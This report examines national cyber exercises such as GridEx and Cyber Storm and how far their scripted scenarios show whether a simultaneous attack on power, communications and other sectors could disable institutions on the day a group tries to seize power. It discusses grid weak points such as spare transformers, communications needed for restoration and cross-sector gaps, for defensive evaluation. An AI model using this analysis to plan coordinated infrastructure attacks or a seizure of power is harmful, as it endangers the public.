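# National cyber exercises as evidence about simultaneous attacks on infrastructure

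## What national cyber exercises are and what they are asked to prove

A national cyber exercise is a rehearsal in which government agencies, companies or armed forces practise responding to a simulated cyberattack on systems that a country depends on. GridEx, the North American electricity industry's exercise, drew more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations in November 2023, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, is the non-profit body that sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's power grid. The next round, in November 2025, drew more than 370 organisations, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA). Cyber Storm, a US government series, involves several sectors at once. A sector is a branch of critical infrastructure, such as electricity,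 gas, water, telecommunications or finance. In Locked Shields, teams defend the networks of an invented country against live attacks.

If thousands of professionals struggle in a simulated attack on many sectors, does that show that a real one would work? The question matters particularly for judging whether a small group could disable many national institutions by cyberattack on the day it tries to seize power. No group has done this, so exercises look like the nearest substitute for real cases. How good a substitute each exercise is depends largely on whether a planner's script, the players' actions or the behaviour of real machines decided its outcome.

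### Types of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, participants sit together and discuss what they would do, without operating any system. A facilitator describes an emergency and asks who would call whom and who has the authority to decide. Tabletops are cheap, and the organisation that wants one normally runs and pays for it. For a national tabletop, that may be a ministry, a regulator or an industry body.

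Staff in distributed play stay at their normal places of work and respond to the scenario, which usually reaches them by email or telephone. The format resembles what the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) calls a functional exercise. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* explains that such an exercise runs in a realistic, real-time setting, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. NERC runs GridEx this way, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has done for most rounds of Cyber Storm. Congress mandated the Cyber Storm series, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*. The host pays for the central planning, and each participant pays for its own staff's time. NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx II After-Action Report* (2014) records that organisations in GridEx II, the 2013 round, could therefore choose how much to take on. Full players helped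 to plan the exercise and dealt with outside bodies during it, while the rest followed the scenario internally.

In a live-fire exercise, a red team attacks working computers on a closed test network and blue teams defend them. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Estonia organises one such exercise, Locked Shields; the centre's member nations finance it and send their own teams. In *Train as you fight*, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky (2026) recommend that civilian agencies adopt the military habit of realistic practice.

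In trials on real equipment, engineers work on substations and other apparatus disconnected from the public grid. They may attempt a black start, which means restarting a power grid after a total shutdown without outside power. Few organisations can afford to build such a site, so governments tend to pay. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the best-known series.

In a red-team test, an organisation's leaders authorise a team to try to break into its live network, often without warning the staff who defend it. The organisation may hire a private firm, or a government team may do the work at public expense. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) describes tests of a water facility and a government organisation by CISA's own red team.

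Some people would not call all five of these exercises. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes tests from exercises. A test measures whether a system works, in conditions as close as possible to everyday operation, for example by cutting the power to a server. An exercise simulates an emergency to find out whether a plan holds up. By these definitions, equipment trials and red-team tests are mostly tests, while tabletops and distributed play are mostly exercises. The guide covers single organisations and expressly excludes large events with many participants. Measurement is much harder at national scale, and nearly all the well-known national events are exercises.

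### How a scripted exercise runs

GridEx and Cyber Storm both follow a script. American planners usually write such scripts using the method in FEMA's manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The programme was still running in June 2026, when a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited comments on its paperwork.

Planners first set objectives, such as showing that a city can send out a public alert within fifteen minutes, and then choose a scenario that gives players the chance to meet them. Next they write a master scenario events list, a timeline of everything that should happen. Many entries are injects, which are pieces of scenario news, such as "this substation has failed", that staff give players during the exercise. Other entries are expected actions, which players should take in response. If a player misses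 an important expected action, staff release a spare inject, called a contingency inject, so that the exercise can still reach its objective.

Exercise control is the group of staff who release injects, keep the exercise on course and play organisations that are absent. In GridEx II, exercise control worked from a building in Herndon, Virginia, and played telecom operators, equipment vendors and some grid operators. About 500 planners and 1,500 players took part. Exercise control emailed the injects to a lead planner at each organisation, who could adapt them to the local system before passing them on. The players had some training in how the exercise would work, but the planners hid the scenario from them.

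Scenario time in such an exercise runs at a different pace from real time. NERC set one hour of play in GridEx II to equal about four hours of the scenario. On the published timetable, a little under eleven hours of play represented thirty-six hours of crisis, and the script skipped a day between the second and third stages. This can distort the delays seen in play. A telephone call that lasts twenty real minutes takes well over an hour of scenario time, so it looks slower than it would be in a real crisis. A repair that would take a crew two days takes no time at all if the next inject announces that the crew has finished.

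Afterwards the evaluators compare what players did with what the plans required, using their own notes, surveys and a group discussion held immediately after play. The organisers' after-action report sorts the observations into strengths and areas for improvement. Under the HSEEP doctrine, senior leaders from the participating bodies review the draft before a meeting to seek consensus on the findings and corrections. NERC promised GridEx II participants that the report would name nobody and that nothing they disclosed would lead to regulatory action. Those promises probably made people more candid, but they also mean that an outsider can seldom tell which organisation failed at what, or how many tried the same task and succeeded. NERC still publishes a report after each round, most recently on 2 March 2026 for GridEx VIII, with recommendations from both the distributed play and the executives'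 tabletop, as APPA noted.

### Scripted and observed outcomes

A blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* on the Massachusetts state government's website has spaces for the expected and the actual time of an event, the text of the inject, the expected action and the expected outcome. Here is how a planner at an invented utility might fill one in:

> 10:40, by email to the control room. "Hill Street substation is down and will not restart. 40,000 customers have no power." Expected action: the shift supervisor calls the telephone company to ask whether the data line to the substation is working.

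The substation is down only in the planners' script; nobody broke into anything and no switch opened. This is a scripted outcome, a result that the planners wrote in advance, and they could have written it even if the attack behind it were impossible. Suppose the supervisor then calls the number in the emergency plan and finds that it belongs to someone who retired last year. She tries two others, and by 11:20 nobody at the utility has reached the telephone company. This is an observed outcome, one that depended on what players or machines did, and it reveals a real fault in the plan.

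Even an observed outcome must be interpreted carefully. A failure to reach the telephone company is informative if the company took part in the exercise, but if exercise control was playing the company, the line may have been busy only because too few people were answering too many calls. The control room for GridEx II had four groups of desks, with three telephones to a table, for an exercise with 234 organisations. Success can also mislead, because a supervisor who makes the right decision after a contingency inject, which prompts players towards an expected action, has not shown that she would have made it unprompted.

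The length of an outage is the figure most likely to cause confusion. The GridEx II tabletop brought together 31 industry executives and senior officials for a little over five hours. They discussed the situation one hour, two days and one month after the attack, spending about 75 minutes on each. The agenda for the one-month discussion already stated that the electricity supply had partly returned, so that month is not evidence of how long recovery would take.

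### Cascading and common-mode failure

Exercises across many sectors deal with two kinds of widespread failure. In a cascading failure, one system fails and causes others that depend on it to fail. For example, a power cut can force mobile telephone masts onto batteries, and the telephones stop working when the batteries run out some hours later. In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component or a weakness. If banks, hospitals and airlines all use the same security program, one faulty update can stop their computers on the same morning, even if none of them depends on the others.

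Cascades take time, and batteries, fuel tanks or staff who can work by hand may halt them, so an attacker cannot easily control when the last sector fails. A common-mode failure, which comes from a shared weakness, can hit every organisation that has the affected component at once, but those may not be the organisations the attacker cares about. Judging the risk of a cascade requires knowing how long each sector can last without the others, while judging the risk of a common-mode failure requires a count of which organisations use which components.

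Organisers can script either kind of failure in a single sentence. In Cyber Storm II, in 2008, CISA wanted players to gauge the cascading effects of a cyber disaster on other infrastructure. That gives players practice in thinking about how sectors depend on each other, but if the cascade is an inject, its appearance is not evidence about real batteries. Organisers can also leave cascades out. The GridEx II tabletop excluded detailed discussion of other sectors to save time for discussing how to restore power.

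### The seizure-day attack

In this report, a seizure-day attack is a cyberattack meant to disable many national institutions at a chosen time, so that a group can take power while those institutions cannot respond. The plan fails unless the attackers gain access to many systems, cause disruption at the chosen hour, spread it across sectors, make it outlast the response, and achieve a political result.

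Each link needs its own evidence, because the facts that decide one have little to do with the next. A red-team test can show that skilled attackers can get into a particular organisation, but not whether they could get into two hundred and stay there unnoticed until a given date. Every further organisation is another chance of discovery, and one discovery may alert the rest. Access also doesn't guarantee an effect. Someone who can read a utility's email doesn't necessarily control its switches, and equipment differs from site to site, so an attack that works at one may do nothing at another.

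How far disruption spreads across sectors depends on the batteries, fuel and shared software just described. How long it lasts depends on how quickly engineers can replace equipment, rebuild computers or run things by hand. Trials on real equipment give more direct evidence of that speed than any discussion can.

The political result is the least technical link in the chain and the hardest to rehearse. During a blackout, soldiers, judges and officials can still meet in person, use radios or send messengers, and they can refuse to obey a group that announces it is in charge. The group must also issue orders and tell the public who now governs, which a blackout makes harder. Even a perfect demonstration that attackers can cut power for a week would not show whether a group could then take control. Estimating the chance that the whole chain succeeds therefore requires multiplying the probability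 of each link, given that the earlier ones have held.

### What organisers want from an exercise

Organisers run these exercises to test and improve readiness, not to estimate any of those chances. FEMA's HSEEP defines an exercise as an activity to "develop, assess, or validate plans, policies, procedures, and capabilities". CISA says Cyber Storm aims to examine how well organisations can respond, practise decisions between agencies, and check that information reaches the people who need it. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu says the purpose is to find delays while there is still time to fix them. If a responder cannot reach anyone with authority to decide, she counts that as a finding about readiness. She also says that partners often disagree about what success is. One team may be satisfied when an alarm goes off, and another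 only when someone has investigated and contained the intrusion. Counts of "successes" from different exercises may therefore not be comparable.

Planners also choose how severe to make a scenario with the aim of finding gaps. In 2012, industry leaders and US officials agreed that the GridEx II scenario would be "intentionally severe", to raise policy questions beyond any the industry had yet faced. The simulated attack exceeded the industry's normal capacity to respond, and NERC reports that the tabletop participants accepted it as within the realm of possibility so that they could get on with the lessons. This is sensible for training, but it gives no information about how likely such an attack is.

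A scripted exercise cannot by itself show how likely an attacker is to succeed. It can provide evidence about P(poor response | outage), the probability that the response goes badly once the power is out. But estimating the attacker's chance of success also requires P(outage | attempt), the probability that an attempt causes an outage, and the script sets that to one. To estimate it, someone would have to let attackers try to cause an outage and count how often they fail.

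Some of the artificial conditions in exercises favour the defenders, so a reader cannot simply discount the results as exaggerating the danger. The organisations in GridEx II knew the date months ahead and had staff ready, and they received the injects through an email system that had to keep working for the exercise to continue.

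## GridEx: the North American electricity industry under a scripted attack

GridEx has taken place every two years since 2011, which gives a long record of one industry practising against scripted attacks. NERC runs it through the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), the unit that warns utilities about threats. GridEx IX will take place in 2027. Registration was open by October 2026, when the programme's manager, Jesse Sythe, gave an interview to the security consultancy Gate 15 (2026).

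Since 2013 each round has had two parts. In the distributed play, which usually lasts two days, players carry out response tasks, such as finding the right telephone number and calling it. In the executive tabletop, company heads and senior officials discuss a severe emergency for several hours and give opinions about how the response would go. NERC publishes the recommendations from both parts in one report, so readers have to check whether a finding describes what players did or what executives expected.

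### Who takes part

The first round had 75 organisations and GridEx V, in 2019, had more than 500, according to Security Magazine. The number of organisations fell in each of the next two rounds. GridEx VII, in 2023, had 252, the fewest since 2013, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report*, although the number of individual players grew. Both figures rose in 2025, to 378 organisations and more than 28,000 people, according to *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026), an article by SkySafe, a company that sells drone detection.

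| Round | Organisations | People | People per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx II (2013) | 234 | about 2,000 | 9 |
| GridEx V (2019) | over 500 | about 7,000 | 14 |
| GridEx VII (2023) | 252 | over 15,000 | 60 |
| GridEx VIII (2025) | 378 | over 28,000 | 74 |

Between 2019 and 2025 the number of organisations fell by about a quarter while the number of people quadrupled, so the organisations taking part must have enrolled far more of their own staff. This is useful if the extra people would have to act in a crisis, but a headcount does not distinguish a control-room operator who played for two days from an office worker who read a few injects.

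Many of the newcomers in 2025 were small. E-ISAC had designed new ways for small and medium utilities to take part, with materials they could easily adapt. NRECA's *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill* reports that the number of participating electric cooperatives, which are customer-owned utilities, rose from 35 to 77. That increase accounts for about a third of the 126 extra organisations. Graham (2025), the chief security officer of one cooperative, cites E-ISAC's figure of a 70 percent increase in small and medium utilities and also mentions a rise in Canadian participants.

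Changes of this size make it hard to compare one round with another. If a larger share of players struggled in 2025 than in 2023, the industry might have become worse prepared, or the exercise might have attracted small companies with fewer specialists. Participation is also voluntary. A utility that neglects emergency planning seems less likely to commit two days of staff time, so GridEx players are probably better prepared than the industry as a whole.

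### GridEx VIII: drones and communication

APPA reported that the distributed play of GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025 and the tabletop on 20 November. Utility Dive, a trade publication, described the premise as a coordinated attack by a hostile state. The planners added a sporting event and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). SkySafe also lists cyberattacks, physical incidents at substations and disruption to telecommunications in the scenario.

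In one part of the scenario, several drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station, the area of switches and transformers that connects the station to the grid. Drone activity contributed to load shedding, in which operators cut off some customers to keep demand within the remaining supply. The planners had decided that the drones would reach the equipment and that the damage would matter, so the exercise could not support SkySafe's conclusion that it "showed that drones can be used to coordinate attacks" on infrastructure. Better evidence comes from wars in which armies have used drones, and from a 2020 crash in the United States. According to Utility Dive, federal agencies warned after the crash that someone appeared to have modified the drone to target energy infrastructure.

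The participants' complaint about the law is stronger because it would hold even without a scripted attack. NERC's Kimberly Mielcarek told Utility Dive that the Federal Aviation Administration treats a drone like any other aircraft and grants very few exceptions to people who want to stop one in flight. Utilities can use sensors to learn the normal pattern of drone traffic near a site, but she said they can deal with a drone only after it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". Players also reported that government agencies give differing guidance on which laws apply to detection and which technologies a company may use.

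NERC's main recommendation on drones was for the US and Canadian governments to work with industry to identify technology that utilities can legally use, and to clarify what help the government would give. NERC also wants clear guidance on restricting drone flights over infrastructure, according to the news site Unmanned Airspace. Utilities have an interest in these conclusions. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, is seeking changes that would let companies intercept drones over their property. The finding may still be correct, and a lawyer can check it without an exercise.

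The law has also changed since the November exercise. In December 2025 the annual US defence authorisation act gave state and local police wider powers to detect and stop drones that pose a credible threat, according to Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, an airspace security firm, in Utility Dive. A utility that sees a drone approaching may now get more help from its local police, so the players' discussion may understate what a utility can arrange.

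In another GridEx VIII recommendation, NERC advised reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council to improve their communication so that they can still coordinate in a large emergency, according to the security news site ThreatBeat. A reliability coordinator oversees the grid across a wide region and can order utilities to take emergency action, such as load shedding. The council is a group of utility chief executives and industry leaders who represent the industry to the federal government.

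If coordinators and the council lost contact, the people who know most about the state of the grid could no longer brief the people who advise the government. Officials might then promise power to a city that the operators were about to cut off. The recommendation is credible evidence that the industry sees a weakness in its arrangements, but not of how often contact would fail, because a single missed call or a worried executive could have prompted it.

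### GridEx VII: from lost data to "one month later"

GridEx VII, held in November 2023, shows how planners can build a long crisis from a few scripted events. The scenario began with the loss of data links between control centres, where operators monitor and adjust their part of the grid. Each centre receives readings from its own substations every few seconds and exchanges selected readings with neighbouring centres. Power flows between their areas, so a fault in one can overload a line in the next.

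Operators feed these readings into a computer model that estimates the flow on each major line. The software then repeatedly calculates what would happen if any one line or power station failed. Without the neighbours' readings, the estimate becomes unreliable near the boundary and sometimes further in. Losing the data links doesn't itself cut the power, which travels over separate lines. Operators can telephone their neighbours for readings, reduce the power they send across the boundary and keep more generation in reserve, but they may not notice that a problem on a neighbour's grid is about to spread to theirs.

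The planners scripted the loss of the links, so the exercise did not show how many a real attacker could cut at once. Participants could still usefully explain how they would work without the data, because they know their own fallback procedures, but an explanation is weaker evidence than a demonstration. For example, an operator might say that staff would read figures over the telephone, but that does not show they could do it for hundreds of readings while also dealing with a blackout.

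Attacks on substations followed. A substation changes the voltage of electricity and directs it between lines. Losing one often doesn't affect customers because power can take another route, but if several fail in the same area, the remaining lines may overload. The earlier loss of data would make overloads harder to manage because operators could see less of what was happening around them. The script fixed the number of substations hit and the extent of the damage.

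The planners then suspended the electricity market. In much of North America, a market operator collects offers from power stations and uses software to choose the cheapest combination that the lines can carry, typically every five minutes. If the market stops, operators can still order individual stations to run, but they lose their usual method of deciding which stations to use and how much to pay them. Within days, a generating company and its bank may ask who will pay for the company's fuel.

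This part of the exercise suited a tabletop particularly well because the answers depend on contracts, credit and legal authority, which the executives knew a good deal about. Daily Energy Insider reported that their recommendations included better operating arrangements for long market disruptions, ways to maintain voice and data communications, and closer coordination between industry and the federal governments. If executives cannot say who would pay a generator after a week without a market, the exercise has exposed a real gap, but it has not tested whether an attacker could stop the market for that long.

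The scenario finally jumped to "one month later", which let participants discuss problems that appear only in a long emergency, such as exhausted staff and companies running out of cash. The jump also separated these later problems from the earlier decisions. The substations would have failed on schedule, and the scenario would have moved ahead a month, however well the executives had handled the loss of data. In a real crisis, good early decisions can reduce or prevent later problems.

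The tabletop participants met again in late March to agree on the recommendations, Daily Energy Insider reports. Their agreement makes companies more likely to act. But the need to agree may also have removed sharper criticisms, since the executives and officials who had to approve the text ran some of the organisations it concerned.

### Restoring power without communications

In its report on the 2021 exercise, GridEx VI, NERC wrote that losing communications would "essentially halt the grid restoration process". Participants reached this judgement in discussion, rather than by disconnecting a telephone network and timing crews as they tried to restore power.

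There are good reasons to take the judgement seriously. After a large blackout, operators start some power stations, energise a line and connect a block of customers, and they must keep supply and demand nearly equal throughout. If a power station produces more than customers use, the frequency rises, and automatic equipment may disconnect the station to protect it. The control room, the power station and the crew at the substation therefore need to agree on each step beforehand. Crews also need to confirm that nobody is working on a line before they energise it, because a mistake can kill someone.

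Telephone networks also need electricity, so the two sectors can hinder each other's recovery. Once a mobile mast's battery runs out, the mast cannot carry the calls that would help an operator restore its power. This cascading failure is plausible, and engineers can partly check for it by finding out which masts serve a substation and how long their batteries last.

The claim that restoration would "halt" is harder to support. Many utilities have their own radio or fibre networks, and they can give satellite telephones to important sites. They can also send staff to substations with written instructions and agreed times for each step, which is slow but allows some work to continue. How much restoration slows would depend on how many of these methods survive and how well staff can use them. People in a meeting cannot establish either point by judgement alone, although they may well know the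 weaknesses of their own systems.

Later exercises have also addressed this problem. According to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, one aim of GridEx VIII was to record the communications technology that organisations have and find where they could strengthen it. The organisers used a planning method called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), in which a company lists four ways to communicate and the order in which staff should try them. The list might start with office telephones and end with radios.

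The US Energy Department runs a Resilient Communications Drill based on lessons from GridEx and its own Clear Path exercises. In the drill, organisations try to reach each other over their backup systems, according to the department's *Connected Under Pressure*. A successful call shows that both ends had working equipment and someone who knew how to use it, so the drill provides an observed result rather than an opinion, as GridEx VI did. However, a single call on a quiet day is easier to complete than hundreds during a blackout, when many organisations may need the same satellite channels.

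### Restoration priorities and spare transformers

GridEx discussions have also raised conflicts over what to restore first. To restart the grid, engineers may have to send the first available power to a remote power station that cannot start without it, while a nearby hospital runs on its generator. A governor may want the hospital restored first, and a defence official may want a military base. After a physical attack, police may want to keep a substation closed while they collect evidence, while the utility may want to send in its repair crew.

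Some of these conflicts are about authority. In 2015 Congress gave the Secretary of Energy power to order emergency measures to protect or restore the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency. An order to supply a particular military base could help national defence but slow restoration across a whole region if operators had to abandon their usual sequence to obey it. Executives and officials can discover such a problem by explaining their plans to each other, without a realistic attack. They cannot learn from the discussion which side would prevail in a crisis or how many hours of delay the argument would cause.

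Another concern is the shortage of spare transformers. The largest ones weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build many to order, so a replacement can take a year or more. A spare at another utility helps only if its voltages are suitable and someone can move it. Moving it may require a special railway wagon, and roads or bridges on the route may be too weak to carry it.

The industry can count its suitable spare transformers, but GridEx's planners decide how many transformers the attack destroys. They can therefore create a shortage in any exercise by writing in enough damage, so a finding that "there were not enough spares" is informative only alongside the number that the scenario required. Ten spares might be ample after an attack on three substations but far too few after an attack on a hundred. A cyberattack that switches equipment off without damaging it might require no replacements.

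### What planners left out

The planners of the GridEx II tabletop largely set other sectors aside and took a severe attack as given, which limits what anyone can conclude from it about an attack on several sectors. An executive who assumed that telephones, gas supplies and banks would work as expected might have been much more optimistic than one who had to plan without them.

The distributed play in the same round compressed thirty-six hours of crisis into less than eleven. This distorted the length of calls and repairs and removed much of the tiredness of a real emergency. Nobody had to work through a night and then brief the next shift, a handover in which information is often lost.

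The planners of GridEx IV, in 2017, left out black start, so the players did not practise restarting a collapsed grid, the hardest kind of recovery. The planners also scripted attacks too weak to cause cascading outages, which left the players with a damaged grid that was still largely running. This gave many of them more to do, since after a complete collapse most utilities would have to wait for outside power before they could reconnect customers.

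The planners assumed a severe outage in GridEx II and prevented the grid from collapsing in GridEx IV. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the first outcome as a forecast or the second as a reason to dismiss the danger. Although the two exercises had the same name and organiser, the reports cannot show whether the grid became more or less resilient between 2013 and 2017.

E-ISAC and its partners try to make GridEx scenarios reflect current threats, and Security Magazine lists Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, among the events they have watched. A reported attack can show that a particular method is possible, but not that someone could use it against dozens of different companies at the same hour, which is usually the larger assumption in a GridEx scenario.

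### What NERC could observe

After GridEx VII, NERC surveyed the 252 participating organisations, and 82 responded. The organisers could not watch play inside the companies, so much of what they learned about the distributed play came from participants' accounts of their own performance. Even an honest respondent may not know about a message that never arrived. A supervisor who waited an hour for information may blame the sender when the message is sitting unread in a colleague's inbox.

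The survey's response rate was 33 percent. Of the organisations that replied, 7 percent had coordinated with a water utility, which is about six if all 82 answered that question. The share for the whole exercise would be about 2 percent if none of the 170 other organisations had coordinated with a water utility, and about 70 percent if all of them had. It is probably much closer to 2 percent, because an organisation that made the effort to contact a water utility also seems more likely to complete the survey, but the replies are not enough to confirm this.

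For estimating how water and electricity would fare together, the low figure mainly means that very few respondents tested the connection. It does not mean that utilities tried to coordinate and failed. A player who received no inject about water may have had no reason to call the local water company, and that company may not have been taking part.

The median respondent coordinated with two outside partners. A real attack on the grid could require a utility to speak to its reliability coordinator, neighbouring utilities, police, telephone companies, equipment suppliers and several levels of government. GridEx VII brought thousands of people together on the same days, but most of the organisations that replied seem to have practised largely by themselves or with a couple of partners. A national exercise with 252 organisations may therefore provide very little evidence about relations between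 them, which would matter in a seizure-day attack because it would try to disable several sectors together.

GridEx VIII included telecommunications, natural gas and water organisations, according to SkySafe. Players could therefore make more realistic calls to those sectors. It would be useful to know how many players tried to reach another sector, how many got through and how long it took. Exercise controllers could collect some of this by asking both the caller and the recipient to record the time of each contact.

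Some companies probably have better evidence than NERC can publish. According to Gate 15, before Sythe joined E-ISAC in 2022, he coordinated five rounds of GridEx at a Connecticut control centre of the utility Eversource, where he developed scenarios for a full-fidelity simulator. A grid simulator calculates how the network would respond to an operator's actions. If an operator opens the wrong switch, a line on the screen may overload, even if no planner wrote that into the script. The result depends on both the operator's actions and how accurately the simulator represents the real grid.

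A company can use such a session to compare operators, repeat a difficult situation and see whether training helps. Outsiders would learn more if several companies ran the same simulated emergency and published anonymous results. GridEx's public reports mostly contain recommendations for the industry, understandably, since detailed results could expose weaknesses.

### Improving plans and judging the attacker

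The organisers' reply to these criticisms is that they are trying to improve plans. Before the 2019 round, Matt Duncan of NERC said that GridEx was "purposely designed to overwhelm even the most prepared organizations" so that they could become more resilient (Lyngaas, 2019). After GridEx VII, E-ISAC's chief executive, Manny Cancel, said of the lessons that "we have no use if we don't put them into practice" (Daily Energy Insider).

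By that standard GridEx has had some success. After GridEx III, in 2015, the industry's coordinating council set up a scheme through which utilities can lend each other cybersecurity specialists. Several organisations had begun to act on GridEx VII's recommendations by the time the report came out, and the Energy Department's communications drill lets companies practise one of the weak points. According to Security Magazine, past participants consistently report that GridEx has helped them assess and improve their response. That is encouraging, although people who found the exercise useless may have stopped taking part.

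GridEx planners aim to overwhelm players, however, so the players' difficulties are a poor guide to the danger. If planners keep adding problems until an organisation struggles, the struggle is partly a result of their persistence, and a single overwhelming scenario mostly shows that some level of disruption is too much. Planners could instead measure how much an organisation handles before it struggles. For example, they could give similar control rooms one, three or six failed substations and note when each lost track of events or missed an essential call. Comparable results at several levels of severity would show how much disruption a response can absorb.

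A reader can test a GridEx finding by asking whether it would still hold without the attack. The restrictions on stopping drones, the uncertainty about who pays generators when a market closes, and the need for communications during restoration would all matter after a severe storm or an accidental fault too. The exact effect of communications on the speed of restoration is unknown. The finding that a coordinated attack blacked out a region fails the test, because the planners assumed it.

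The surviving findings are of limited use in estimating a seizure-day attack. They identify reasons why an outage might last longer than engineers would like. They also give defenders specific things to fix, which should make a slow response less likely if companies follow the advice. They don't show whether a small group could cause the outage at its chosen hour.

### Why the scenarios do not measure recovery time

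As in the GridEx II tabletop, the planners of GridEx VII chose how long the emergency would last. Their phrase "one month later" could easily be misread as a claim that experts expect a cyberattack to cause a month-long emergency. The planners could have written "one week later" and the same executives could still have had a useful discussion, so the scripted duration is not evidence of how long real repairs would take.

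A real recovery time depends on quantities that people can easily skip in a discussion. In a hypothetical case, an attack destroys twelve large transformers at a utility that has five suitable spares and two installation crews. Each crew needs two weeks to move and install a transformer, so four spares are working after four weeks and the fifth after six. The other seven replacements have to come from a manufacturer. With four crews, all five spares would be working after four weeks. More crews would not help after that until another transformer arrived.

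Even this calculation gives only the time needed to repair equipment, which may be very different from how long a blackout lasts. Operators might supply most customers through other substations on the first day, though the grid would be fragile. A few places with no alternative route might wait much longer. If the attackers had only opened switches and left the transformers intact, staff might be able to close the switches by hand within hours, provided they could reach the sites and confirm that it was safe.

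The executives in GridEx may know many of the relevant numbers, and their estimates could be better than an outsider's. To use those estimates as evidence of how long an outage would last, NERC would need to ask each executive privately for a range before the discussion, along with the damage, staff and spares they assumed. It could then compare the ranges with what happened in real outages. The date given for the next stage of the scenario doesn't provide this information, and neither does the participants' willingness to continue from that date. Engineers have timed parts of the restoration work on real equipment, but on networks far smaller than the one in a GridEx scenario.

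## Cyber Storm and other exercises across several sectors

GridEx concentrates on the electricity industry, while Cyber Storm puts companies from about a dozen sectors through the same simulated attack, together with the federal agencies that would help them. The US Department of Homeland Security started this series of national cyber exercises in 2006, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, now runs one about every two years.

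The after-action reports repeatedly describe players struggling to recognise that separate incidents belong to one attack, to work out who is in charge, and to share information while it is still useful. All three problems would help the attackers in a seizure-day attack. However, an exercise designed to test coordination will probably reveal coordination problems whether or not they are serious, so it is hard to tell from their recurrence how serious they are.

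### How Cyber Storm works

Play normally lasts three days. In the ninth round, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), the exercise control team worked from CISA's headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, and ran the exercise for players in different locations. Players receive injects (scripted scenario updates) by email and telephone, and can follow a simulated news and social media site that carries press stories and customer complaints. Each organisation deals with an attack on itself and has to decide when to tell others about it.

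The players include lawyers, press officers and senior managers as well as technicians, so a company can discover that its lawyers need a day to approve a statement its press office wants within the hour. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* explains that the exercise never touches live systems.

| Round | Main focus | Organisations | People |
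|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm I (2006) | Energy, air transport, IT, communications | over 115 | about 500 |
| Cyber Storm V (2016) | Healthcare, retail, IT, communications | over 100 | over 1,200 |
| Cyber Storm 2020 | Core internet services | about 210 | about 2,000 |
| Cyber Storm VIII (2022) | Industrial control systems | over 100 companies and 33 federal bodies | over 2,000 |
| Cyber Storm IX (2024) | Cloud services, food and agriculture | over 200 | over 2,200 |

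The fourth round, which ended in 2013, is missing from the table because it consisted of 15 smaller exercises. According to CISA, the Department of Homeland Security intended them to test particular abilities and to prepare newcomers for later rounds.

These numbers are large for an exercise but small compared with the number of organizations in the country. The ninth round included a little over 100 companies and similar bodies from 12 sectors. Food and agriculture accounted for 30 of them, leaving an average of six or seven for each of the other sectors. Half a dozen telephone companies or banks can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is in their industry.

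### The scenarios and their main findings

The first Cyber Storm exercise, in February 2006, involved energy, air transport, information technology and communications. Players coped fairly well with single incidents but had trouble connecting them. The Department of Homeland Security drew eight lessons from the exercise, including some on the links between incidents in different sectors, the division of responsibilities and communication with the public.

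In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what the department had done about those lessons. Of the 66 activities the department had listed, it had completed most, 16 were under way without a completion date, and 7 were still plans. The GAO warned that later exercises might repeat the first one's lessons. The department had already held Cyber Storm II by the time the GAO published the audit in September.

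The audit is useful because it examined what happened after the exercise. But many of the activities were meetings or revisions of procedures, which an agency can complete without solving the problem. A meeting between government and industry, for instance, does not show that either side will call the other sooner during an attack. The best check would have been to give players the same problem again and see whether they handled it better.

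Cyber Storm 2020 concerned three services that most of the internet relies on. The domain name system turns a website's name into a numerical address, certificate authorities vouch for a website's identity, and a routing protocol carries information between networks about where to send traffic. A failure in any of them could affect companies in every sector, so the scenario was well suited to studying common-mode failure.

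The planners, however, decided how far the failure spread. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2021), they wrote a "ground truth", the hidden account of what had really happened, in which two hostile states shared tools with criminals and activists. Each organisation then chose one of eight storylines, with different effects, for its own part of the exercise. This probably made the exercise more relevant to each company, but it also means that the range of damage across sectors partly reflects what participants wanted to practise. CISA later credited the round with raising awareness of long-standing weaknesses in these core services, which was worthwhile, although specialists already knew about them.

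Cyber Storm VIII, in March 2022, simulated attacks on office networks and on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves. It was also the first round to include the water sector. One of the five main findings in CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022) is that the staff responsible for office networks and those responsible for control systems need to coordinate their response. An office technician may want to disconnect every suspect computer immediately, while a plant engineer first needs to know whether the pumps will keep running.

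Cyber Storm IX, in April 2024, dealt with cloud services, in which companies rent computing from a provider instead of running their own machines. Many customers were surprised by how little of their data a provider can see during an incident. Most had not studied the contract terms that govern how much help the provider owes them and how long restoring an account may take. This is one of the better findings in the series because it concerns most participants and because the contracts were real, so these companies would have entered an actual attack without having studied them.

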